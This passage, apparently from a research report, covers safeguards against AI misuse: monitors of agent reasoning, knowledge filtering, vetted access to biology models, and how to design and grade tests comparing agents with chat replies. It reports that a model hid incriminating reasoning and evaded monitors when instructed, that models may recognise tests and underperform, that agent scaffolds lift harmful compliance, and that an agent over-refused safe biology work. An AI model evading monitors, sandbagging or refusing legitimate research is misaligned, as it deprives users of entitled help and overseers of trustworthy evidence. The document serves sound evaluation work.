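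By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring customers' agents in this way too. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions in real time whenever customers use Astra with tools, and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. This monitor, too, looks for the model's own misbehaviour, while separate classifiers and account checks look for misuse.

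The usefulness of monitoring a model's reasoning depends on what the model writes in it. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards in 2025 and found three weaknesses, each of which let testers get past some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI considered monitoring the reasoning more robust than checking only the final output, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do, but warned that relying so heavily on this monitoring could create a single point of failure.

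OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen less misbehaviour overall from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, so these tests don't suggest that Astra usually hides what it is doing. But they make it important for monitors to check tool calls and results, which record what the agent did even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

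Account monitoring covers a longer period than a single run. For ChatGPT agent, automated systems and biological-threat experts look for customers trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them, try to keep them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers. Every tester active in that period was placed in the queue for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. But the testers were trying hard to obtain dangerous material over a short period. The test is much weaker evidence that monitoring would catch someone who makes a few ambiguous requests over several months.

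OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, because a user's intent may not be clear from any single message. Both measures let OpenAI act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, since a wrongly flagged customer loses some answers but keeps the account.

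Most of the evidence on these deployed systems comes from the company that sells them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. If they can publish how often the monitors miss harmful runs and interrupt harmless ones, outsiders will be able to judge these systems much better.

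### Knowledge removal when an agent can look things up

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works without a monitor, but it protects only against what the model would otherwise have known. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well removal works and what happens when the model is given the missing information as text.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The simplest version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final training phase, a more selective version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the simplest version would have discarded, so it removed about 5% of documents instead of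 9%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they performed about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

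The filtered models also largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas people can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Adding documents with deliberate errors to teach the models false information worked less well. The filtered models' scores often rose, perhaps because the documents still made them more familiar with the subject.

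The researchers tested whether the filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. With help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered the questions once without the relevant abstract and once with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, which the models had gained from the rest of their training data.

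A web search puts a document into the model's context in the same way, so web access weakens this safeguard wherever the missing information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues add that the agent would probably offer little uplift in such cases, because a person could run the same search. This argument, like the early sceptics' argument about chatbots, is more convincing for a single fact than for work that combines many pages.

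The experiment may also exaggerate how easily an agent could make up for filtering. The researchers gave the model a passage they knew contained the answer. A real agent has to think of the right search, recognise a useful page and notice when a source is wrong, and a model that knows little about the subject may do all of these badly. The pages Nawal and colleagues used seemed to work mainly by prompting models to use what they already knew, and a filtered model would know less. Nobody appears to have tested a filtered model as a full research agent, so it isn't clear how much protection remains.

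O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. This kept the models from answering even when they were given the abstract, which filtering had failed to do. However, further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, but not the effects of filtering. The two methods together protected better than either did alone, but no defence in the study, including the combination, passed the hardest test.

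Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, which come without the company's classifiers and account monitoring. A company that runs its own model can also use filtering to control who gets dual-use knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. If the agent can browse freely, this works only for material that isn't on the open web. OpenAI already blocks ChatGPT agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities.

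### Legitimate biology and vetted access

Strict safeguards also hinder researchers whose work resembles a threat. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use biology, a category whose definition includes work on vaccines and medicines. Before the agent's release, 16 testers with relevant doctorates reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, knowing that they would sometimes block safe ones.

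A more accurate classifier can't remove this conflict, because two people may send the same question for different reasons. Vetted access adds information about who is asking. A company checks an organisation in advance and gives it a less restricted version of the model than everyone else gets.

The newest example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and had no extra training. What differs is which questions it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, the two models and an earlier version of Rosalind refused very different shares of the questions:

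| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, for general use | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, for approved organisations | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its predecessor | 1.8% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the questions right and Astra 63.3%, based on each model's most common answer over 32 attempts and with refusals counted as wrong. Since the weights are the same, the 15-point gap roughly shows how much useful knowledge the stricter limits withhold on this test. The gap will be different in everyday research, where fewer questions come so close to the limits. The new model also refuses more than its predecessor, so approved customers have lost some access as the underlying model has become more capable.

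To qualify, an organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and rules on who may use it. A qualified person must review the model's output before it influences experiments, publications or major decisions. Government bodies have a separate route for biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Approved users still can't get help making biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists biological and chemical safeguards alongside trust-based access, so vetting supplements the other protections.

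OpenAI has extended this approach to defenders. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, describes access for approved developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 the company also gave a small group of vetted customers a cybersecurity model built to find and exploit security flaws, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers used them.

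Vetting depends on the customer's own security, because an approved laboratory may have a careless administrator or a dishonest employee. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety of the whole system depends partly on the controls at such organisations, but considers the remaining risk minimal because its conditions are strict. Account monitoring is still useful after approval, especially if it can detect when an account starts doing work unrelated to the organisation's approved purpose.

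The conditions also exclude some legitimate users. A large drug company can easily document its governance, but an independent researcher has no organisation to apply through and has to use the general model, which refuses more often. An agent that stops halfway through a harmless literature review may be less useful to her than a search engine.

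## How to test whether an agent gives more help than a chat reply

Safeguards affect how often a system helps a would-be misuser, while its scaffold and tools affect how good the help is. A test that compares an agent with a chat reply has to measure both how often each helps and how well. It also has to keep everything else equal, which is difficult because an agent usually has web access and a much larger computing budget, and sometimes different safeguards.

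### Sixteen conditions

Testers can separate these influences with a factorial design, an experiment that tries every combination of the factors' settings. Four factors with two settings each give 16 conditions, all using the same underlying model and the same tasks.

| Factor | Settings | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chat reply or agent | What planning and repeated steps add |
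| Web access | Off or on | What current and rare information adds |
| Version | Deployed or helpful-only | How much help the safeguards withhold |
| Budget | Small or large | What more computing adds |

For a chat reply with the web switched on, the program runs a single search on the user's message and adds the results to the prompt. This stretches the definition of a chat reply, but it gives the model current information without letting it plan or search again. An agent with the web switched off can still plan, revise its work or search a tree of its own ideas. When testing the helpful-only version, testers also need to turn off any classifiers, which could block output even when the model doesn't refuse.

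An ordinary chatbot and a complete deep research agent differ in system, web access and budget, so if the agent does better, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. A company deciding whether to give an existing agent web access should compare that agent with and without it. To find out whether planning matters, the company should compare a chatbot with an agent when both have web access and the same budget.

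The design also shows whether one factor changes the effect of another. Suppose that testers mark answers to the heating-grant question out of 100 and get these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | Web off | Web on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 30 | 45 |
| Agent | 35 | 75 |

Web access adds 15 points to the chat reply and 40 to the agent, which can use one result to choose its next search. The agent's advantage is 5 points without the web and 30 with it. Testers who ran only the conditions without web access would conclude that the agent gives little more help than the chat reply.

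If an agent uses a hundred times as many tokens as a chat reply, its advantage may come from the extra computing. In the Game of 24, for example, 150 direct attempts solved nearly as many games as a tree search. Testers can give both systems the same budget to see whether the scaffold makes better use of it, but they then need a rule for choosing among the many chat replies that the budget allows. They can also let each system use its normal budget to see what a customer would get from each product. Both comparisons are legitimate if testers report the tokens, tool calls, time and cost for each system.

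Testers should count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, because an agent's program sends the growing context back to the model at every step. If the context grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 40 steps, it ends up 80,000 tokens long. By then the model has taken in

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40) = 1.64 \text{ million}$$

tokens, about twenty times the length of the final record.

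### Compliance multiplied by quality

If a refusal gives no help at all, the help to expect from one attempt is

$$H = p \times q$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system complies and $q$ is the average quality of its output when it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are also invented:

| | Compliance $p$ | Quality $q$ | Expected help $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
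| Agent | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The agent gives 0.30 more expected help. To split this gap, we can first raise compliance while keeping quality at the chat level, and then raise quality:

$$(0.50 - 0.10) \times 0.5 = 0.20 \qquad 0.50 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.10$$

On this account, compliance explains two thirds of the gap. But if we raise quality first, we get a different split:

$$0.10 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.02 \qquad (0.50 - 0.10) \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

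Now compliance explains nearly all of the gap. The split changes because 0.08 of the gap (0.40 × 0.20) arises only when compliance and quality both rise, and that part is counted under whichever factor rises second. A report can avoid the problem by giving all three parts: 0.20 from compliance alone, 0.02 from quality alone and 0.08 from the two together.

A developer can choose between safeguards by comparing how much each would reduce the agent's expected help, which starts at 0.35. Bringing its refusals back to the chat level would reduce this to 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, while limiting its tools until its output was no better than a chat reply would reduce it only to 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25. In this example the developer should work on refusals first, even though the agent also writes better answers.

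In a real test, $q$ is subject to selection bias because testers can grade only the requests that a system answered. If the chatbot answers only easy requests and the agent also answers difficult ones, the agent's average quality could be lower even if it did better on every request they both answered. Running helpful-only versions of both systems on the full set of requests removes this bias. It also removes what *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) calls a "refusal gate" in front of the model's abilities.

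A helpful-only model is an imperfect stand-in for the deployed one because its output can differ in ways unrelated to refusing. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial with human participants, the research-only version of GPT-4 wrote longer lists than the ordinary version and more readily cited web addresses, some of which it had invented.

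An average can also mislead, because an average quality of 0.7 could mean that every output is 70% complete, or that 70% of outputs are perfect and the rest worthless. When a task fails unless every step is right, the share of outputs above a high pass mark is more informative than the average. OpenAI's trial partly allowed for this by giving participants who missed a preliminary step no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

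### How to grade refusals

The simplest way to measure compliance is to search the output for phrases such as "I cannot". This can overcount refusals, since a model may apologise and then do the task, or undercount them, since a model may decline in words the search doesn't cover. OpenAI counted refusals in its trial with a keyword search, which flagged 30 conversations among students and 3 among experts, and with a GPT-4 classifier, which flagged 28 responses among students and 17 among experts. The counts used different units and included some technical errors, so they don't show which method was better, but they do show that the choice of method can change the apparent difference between two groups.

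A more careful grader looks for usable help first. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it contains such help, even if the answer also includes warnings or a length limit cuts it off after the help appears. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise instructs its judge to count partial compliance as compliance. Some answers, such as those that keep repeating the same phrase, are neither help nor refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* includes them in the total, so its refusal and compliance rates may not add up to 100%.

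A chatbot asked to send a threatening email may reply that it can't send emails, then explain how the user could write the threat. This reply states a limitation but doesn't object to the harm. If the grader counts it as a refusal, giving the model an email tool will seem to make it refuse less, even if its willingness hasn't changed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by recording "cannot" and "will not" separately and allowing one answer to contain both.

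That study used a model judge for chat replies and a different measure for tool use. This is sensible because a tool call is easier to recognise than a refusal in prose, but the change of measure could explain some of the gap between the two settings. Testers can check this by having people grade a sample from both settings by the same rules.

An agent may also refuse only after doing most of the work, so its final message isn't enough to grade it. Tur and colleagues had GPT-4o read the whole trajectory of each web task and record refusals and completed tasks separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks that the researchers gave it directly, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models did. Without the separate record of refusals, a reader might have concluded that it was less capable than those models.

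### How to grade quality

Many studies score harmful answers with the StrongREJECT rubric. In the version reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a model judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5, and is told to give the higher score when in doubt. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), an overall score of 0 in practice usually means a flat refusal, 0.5 a hedged answer with limited useful content, and 1 full compliance.

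These scores are useful for measuring how far a model goes along with a request, but they are a poor measure of $q$ because nobody checks whether the answer is correct. An agent that relied on the installer's outdated page would report a heating grant of 6,000, with a citation, and the judge could find this convincing and specific. A chat reply that admitted it didn't know the current amount would score lower, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

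Length causes a similar problem. Suppose a rubric for the heating-grant question lists ten facts a good answer should contain. A 300-word chat reply includes six of them and makes one error, while a 3,000-word agent report includes seven and makes five. The agent scores higher if the grader counts only correct facts. But 6 of the 7 claims in the chat reply are right (86%), compared with 7 of 12 in the report (58%), and a reader who can't tell which claims are wrong may do better with the short reply. Length also complicated OpenAI's trial, where people with access to the model wrote longer and more detailed answers. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had found more information or had just written more of it down.

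Blinded experts, who don't know which system or group produced an answer, give the most trustworthy grades on dangerous subjects. In OpenAI's trial, an expert with a doctorate in virology marked answers against a detailed rubric for each task, a second expert confirmed the marks, and a model checked them again. Blinding is harder when experts compare an agent with a chat reply, because headings and a long list of sources reveal which answer is the agent's. Testers can put every answer into the same template, limit its length and have experts check claims one at a time. A model can then grade the remaining answers if its marks agree closely with the experts' on a shared sample.

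### Which web and which tasks

Synthetic tools, such as those in AgentHarm, can show whether an agent will act, but not what it would have found. Testing on the live web shows what an agent finds, but two systems tested a week apart may face different evidence. A cached copy, like the one FutureSearch used, keeps the evidence the same, but it may return nothing for a search the testers didn't foresee, which penalises inventive agents. A sensible compromise is to run the main comparison on cached pages and repeat a smaller part of it on the live web.

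Web access can also let a system find the test answers online. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. An agent may open such a page without anyone noticing. The leak would raise scores only in the conditions with web access, so it would look like a benefit of searching. Testers can write new questions, block known answer pages and search the agent's trajectories for wording from the test.

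A different problem arises when the training data contains the test answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that this makes benchmarks overstate ability, but it can raise the scores of a chat reply as well as an agent's. That may hide a real difference between the two, because a model that has memorized the answer doesn't need to search for it.

Testers can't ask people to carry out dangerous work, so they need a proxy, a harmless task that calls for similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used the task of getting laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. From this pilot study of ten people, they drew five requirements for a good proxy. The first is safety, so even a botched attempt must not create a hazard. The task must also be hard enough that few people in the control group can finish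 it, and it should resemble what the imagined attacker would have to do. It should have separate stages, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. Where possible, testers should measure the outcome with an instrument rather than rely on an observer's impression.

A proxy task should be hard for people without AI and resemble the real situation, but these requirements conflict. The researchers' own task was too easy for people without AI, although staff had helped participants who were stuck. They suggest making such a task harder by limiting time or supplies, or by mislabelling samples. But each artificial obstacle makes the task less like the real situation, and an AI system may be unusually good or bad at handling that obstacle.

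OpenAI took another approach to safety, basing each written task on a different process and organism so that participants couldn't combine their answers into a single plan. As a result, the tasks don't test the work of fitting stages together, where an agent's memory and planning might help most. Bengio and colleagues note a similar gap in cybersecurity, where most tests cover isolated skills. Results also depend on a test's difficulty. One AI system they describe placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

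### Trials with people

To measure what people achieve, testers need to randomly assign participants to different tools. A trial of agents should have at least three arms: people with only a search engine, people with a search engine and a chatbot without tools, and people with a search engine and an agent. Comparing the last two arms shows how much more the agent helps than the chatbot, and comparing each with the search-only arm shows whether AI helps at all. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) criticise an early study for omitting the search-only arm. The study's participants got information from chatbots, but nobody could tell whether they would have found the same information online.

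The search-only arm now takes some effort to set up, because ordinary search engines show AI-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues had control participants switch to a view of Google without these summaries. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the control group who used generative AI, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the people with AI could use several chatbots and a deep research agent, but they could send the agent only one request an hour. The design is well suited to testing whether current AI as a whole helps novices, but it can't separate the agent's contribution from the chatbots'.

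The choice of participants depends on the threat. Testing novices shows whether AI can replace missing training, and testing experts shows whether it speeds up or extends skilled work. Testers who recruit both should give them the same versions of the model. OpenAI gave its experts the helpful-only GPT-4 and its students the ordinary one, mainly for security reasons. A difference in uplift between the groups could therefore come from their expertise or from the model refusing some of the students' requests.

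Trials should last long enough for the agent's advantages to appear. OpenAI's participants had five hours for five tasks, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their most involved tasks. Only 2 of OpenAI's 100 participants ran out of time, but that may just be because the tasks were small, so it doesn't show that five hours is enough to represent a determined attacker's effort.

Training matters because people can use a good model badly. OpenAI taught participants to ask the model for its evidence and to watch for invented facts, but some still ignored the model. Testers should keep these people in the results, since people who choose to use a model may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't, and dropping them would undo the random assignment. It also helps to run the model alone on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat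 the novices who were using them, which suggests the novices weren't getting the best out of the models.

### How many people a trial needs

If few people can complete a task, a trial needs many participants to detect an improvement. Suppose that 5% of people complete a proxy task with a chatbot and 10% with an agent. For a trial to have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size) at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

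$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90\,]}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the square of the difference that testers want to detect. A trial with three arms would need about 1,300 people.

| Completion with chatbot | Completion with agent | People per arm |
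|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 5% | 30% | 33 |

Small trials can detect only large effects. With 50 people per arm, testers would expect two or three completions with the chatbot and five with the agent, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. A statistically insignificant result in such a trial is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Testing many outcomes requires even more people. If testers measure ten outcomes and divide the 5% significance level equally among them, each arm needs about 730 people to detect the same rise on any one outcome. Testers can avoid this increase by naming one main outcome before the trial starts.

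OpenAI questioned whether the usual significance level makes sense for safety tests. It limits false alarms, but missing a real danger may be much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. If testers looked only for an increase and accepted a 20% risk of a false alarm, they could keep 80% power with about 156 people per arm, but one in five harmless agents would appear to provide uplift.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and testers learn more from observing each stage in detail. Observation can show how AI helps or misleads people. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT confidently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But when people vary this much, trials need to be larger or better designed to account for chance, and closely observing ten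 people can't establish how much an agent changes the success rate.

A within-subjects design, in which each person works under more than one condition, needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves. Zhang and colleagues used this design with ten participants without science backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. However, people may carry over what they learn. For example, a participant who has watched an agent plan a search may search better without it the next day.

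Runs with no human involved cost far less, but repeated runs of one task aren't separate pieces of evidence. If $N$ is the total number of runs, $m$ the number of runs per task and $\rho$ the correlation between runs of the same task, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 500 runs provide about as much information as 91 independent runs. Adding tasks would usually help more than repeating the same ones.

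### Drawing out full ability

A test underestimates a system if the testers don't get its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to improve a finished model's results, including tools, agent scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. The institute's researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, then record what worked and what failed so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

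When an agent fails, testers have to decide whether the failure reflects a limit on its ability. METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which testers can easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. If an agent fails the heating-grant task because its browser can't open PDFs, testers should repair the browser and run the task again. If it reads both pages and still relies on the outdated one, the failure is probably real. METR also describes a middle case, in which a fix works on this task but may cause problems on others.

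Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can understate risk by ignoring cases where a system gets stuck on something a human could easily handle. Testers can estimate the effect of human help by letting a person give the agent a fixed number of small hints and recording each one.

Testers also have to put the same effort into the agent and the chatbot. If they spend three weeks improving the agent and five minutes writing the chatbot's prompt, part of the measured difference will come from the extra work. They should improve both systems on practice tasks and compare them on tasks set aside for the test. Otherwise the agent's scaffold may fit the test questions without being better in general.

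How hard testers should work to draw out an agent's abilities depends on whom the test is meant to represent. A lone novice may use a product as it comes, while a well-funded group could build its own scaffold and pay for thousands of runs. A single score from heavily tuned software can't represent both. The AI Security Institute varies its elicitation to match the skills and computing resources of different malicious actors.

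The system itself may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable. An agent's test may be especially easy to recognise if it includes invented companies or websites with no history. Testers can check the trajectory for signs that the model recognised the test, but a model may have done so without saying it.

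### What official documents expect

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most detailed official expectations. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

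Companies that sign the chapter commit to tests that draw out at least as much of a model's ability as relevant misusers could. The tests must also match how the companies expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tool access, so a company planning a deep research product can't rely on tests of chat replies. Its testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Commission's Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. It also calls for engineers who can find software faults and refusals that would make a model seem less able than it is.

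Companies must separately test how well their safeguards work, including under deliberate attack. The Code suggests that they show their results are sound by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, blinding graders, inspecting trajectories in detail and keeping test questions out of training data.

The chapter requires methods that are at least "state of the art", but it sets no token budget or sample size and doesn't require a comparison between an agent and a chat reply. This wording won't go out of date as quickly as a fixed number would, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to judge. A company could meet the requirement on tools by testing only its agent, and the public would then learn how capable the agent is, but not how much the scaffold added.

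The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published testing methods with these requirements. It records that some cybersecurity tests used flexible token limits, and that some tests related to biological and other weapons counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The five-attempt score is a reasonable upper estimate of ability, but developers should report the single-attempt score beside it, because not every user can pick out the right answer.

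Earlier tests fell well short of what the EU expects. Participants in OpenAI's 2024 trial used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, for security reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that tools could have made the model considerably more useful, so the trial isn't evidence of how much an agent would help.

### From a result to a decision

Developers need to decide before a test what result would make them act. Under the Code, they define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. In the factorial design, testing the helpful-only agent with web access and a large budget shows how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and therefore whether the model needs strong ones. Testing the deployed agent shows whether its current safeguards are good enough.

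Nobody has a well-established way to set the threshold for concern. OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 in its trial, but admitted that it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Modest gains multiply from one release to the next, so developers need an absolute limit as well as a limit on improvement over the previous product.

Testers also have to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a company would add safeguards if its agent could complete a proxy task more than 10% of the time, and the agent fails all 20 test runs. An agent with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time, so the company can't confidently conclude that its agent is below the limit. It would need 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident. If it can't do more runs, the cautious choice is to act as though the agent had crossed the limit.

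Finally, a threshold for one task has to fit into an estimate of the whole risk. Peppin and colleagues argue that researchers should study the entire chain of steps leading to harm, because information is only an early part of it. If a project has several independent stages and an agent raises the chance of completing one from 20% to 80%, the whole project becomes four times as likely to succeed. But if another stage still succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the overall chance remains below 0.1%. The same test result could therefore justify urgent action or very little, depending on stages the test didn't cover.

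## What comparisons of agents and chat replies have found

Published comparisons of agents and chat replies cover only parts of the factorial design. One research team ran the same models alone and inside an agent, but most of those models refused nearly every harmful request in chat, which left little chat output to compare. Other tests separate ability from refusal, but many use short questions that give an agent little to do. Agents outperform chat replies in most of this work, by a margin that depends on how the testers treat refusals and on whether the task requires combining many sources or running software.

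### The same models alone and inside a research agent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*. They gave seven open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. Each model first answered directly and then worked inside WebThinker, an open-source deep research agent.

A keyword search counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers also designed a score, DeepREJECT, which rates from 0 to 5 how much useful detail an answer contains. Each cell in the table gives the result for the model alone, then for the agent.

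| Model | No refusal phrase | Judged compliant | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker-32B | 19% → 52% | 1% → 63% | 0.01 → 2.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 7% → 49% | 0% → 42% | 0.01 → 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% → 55% | 1% → 20% | 0.01 → 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 2% → 73% | 1% → 43% | 0.00 → 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16% → 77% | 1% → 10% | 0.01 → 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% → 87% | 0% → 32% | 0.01 → 1.73 |
| DeepResearcher 7B | 19% → 89% | 1% → 22% | 0.00 → 1.87 |

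The agent raised all three measures for every model. A second agent, MiroFlow, similarly raised QwQ-32B's judged compliance from 0% to 16% and its detail score from 0.01 to 2.03.

The size of the change is much less clear, because the measures disagree. The keyword search found no refusal in 87% of Qwen2.5 7B's agent reports, but the judge counted only 32% as compliant. A small model may fill a report with generalities that contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help. On JailbreakBench, another set of 100 harmful requests, the judge considered 35% of QwQ-32B's agent reports compliant, although only 12% lacked a refusal phrase. This is perhaps because a long report can carry a warning and still provide what the user wanted. Human experts read the 313 StrongREJECT reports that the agent produced with QwQ-32B and counted 54% as successful, which is closer to the keyword search's figure for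 the same reports than to the judge's.

### What the detail score counts

The detail score comes from a formula:

$$\text{score} = R \times W \times \frac{K + F}{2}$$

$R$ is 1 if the answer contains any substantive content and 0 if the model refuses. $W$ is the danger of the request, rated from 0 to 5. $K$ is the value of the knowledge in the answer, and $F$ is how far the answer fulfils the harmful intent, both rated from 0 to 1.

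Because $W$ describes the request, the score depends on the request as well as the quality of the answer. A perfect answer to a request at danger level 1 scores 1, while an answer half as good scores 2.5 at level 5. An average of 2.31 therefore doesn't mean the agent's reports were 46% of the way to perfect.

The researchers also tried different weights for $K$ and $F$ on QwQ-32B's JailbreakBench reports. The average was 1.60 when knowledge counted for 30% and intent for 70%, and 1.96 when they swapped the weights. If $k$ and $f$ are the averages of $W \times K$ and $W \times F$, then

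$$0.3k + 0.7f = 1.60 \qquad 0.7k + 0.3f = 1.96$$

which gives $k = 2.23$ and $f = 1.33$. The reports did considerably better at conveying knowledge about the subject than at doing what the harmful request called for.

Some answers that the judge counted as refusals must also have scored above 0. The judge counted 58% of QwQ-32B's StrongREJECT reports as refusals. If those had all scored 0, the average could not have exceeded 0.42 × 5 = 2.1, but it was 2.31. For Qwen2.5 72B, the limit would have been 0.5, but the average was 1.82. Many reports apparently declined the harmful part of a request, or seemed to, and still earned marks for discussing the topic.

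Human experts checked the score by rating the 313 reports on the same four factors. Their average was 2.12, close to the model's 2.31, and the correlation between the two sets of scores across reports was 0.65. Chen and colleagues also report an agreement coefficient of 0.98, but a correlation of 0.65 would limit that coefficient to about 0.79. The correlation is the safer figure to rely on, and it suggests moderate agreement about individual reports.

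On the ordinary StrongREJECT rubric, QwQ-32B scored almost the same alone (0.00) as inside the agent (0.08). Chen and colleagues argue that this rubric underrates reports that give useful material in a neutral, academic tone. They may be right, but their experts' judgments don't independently confirm it, because the experts used the same factors as the new score. Nobody tested whether the details in the reports would work in practice.

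### How much of the gap comes from refusals

QwQ-32B scored 0.01 in chat because it refused. It wrote so few answers there that an uplift of 231 (2.31 divided by 0.01) would be almost no evidence of whether the agent writes better ones. In the earlier formula $H = p \times q$, the experiment measured a large rise in $H$ but left the chat reply's $q$ practically unknown.

The results for GPT-5.4, added in a later revision, give a rough idea of what happens when the chat replies have some content. The judge counted none of its chat replies as compliant, but their average detail score was 1.69. Inside WebThinker, the model scored 1.99, a gain of 0.30, while QwQ-32B gained 2.30. The gain of 0.30 may be noise, because the paper gives three different scores for QwQ-32B inside WebThinker on JailbreakBench with the same weights: 1.78, 2.04 and 2.08.

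The researchers also added parts of the agent to QwQ-32B one at a time, using the StrongREJECT requests:

| Set-up | Detail score | Judged compliant |
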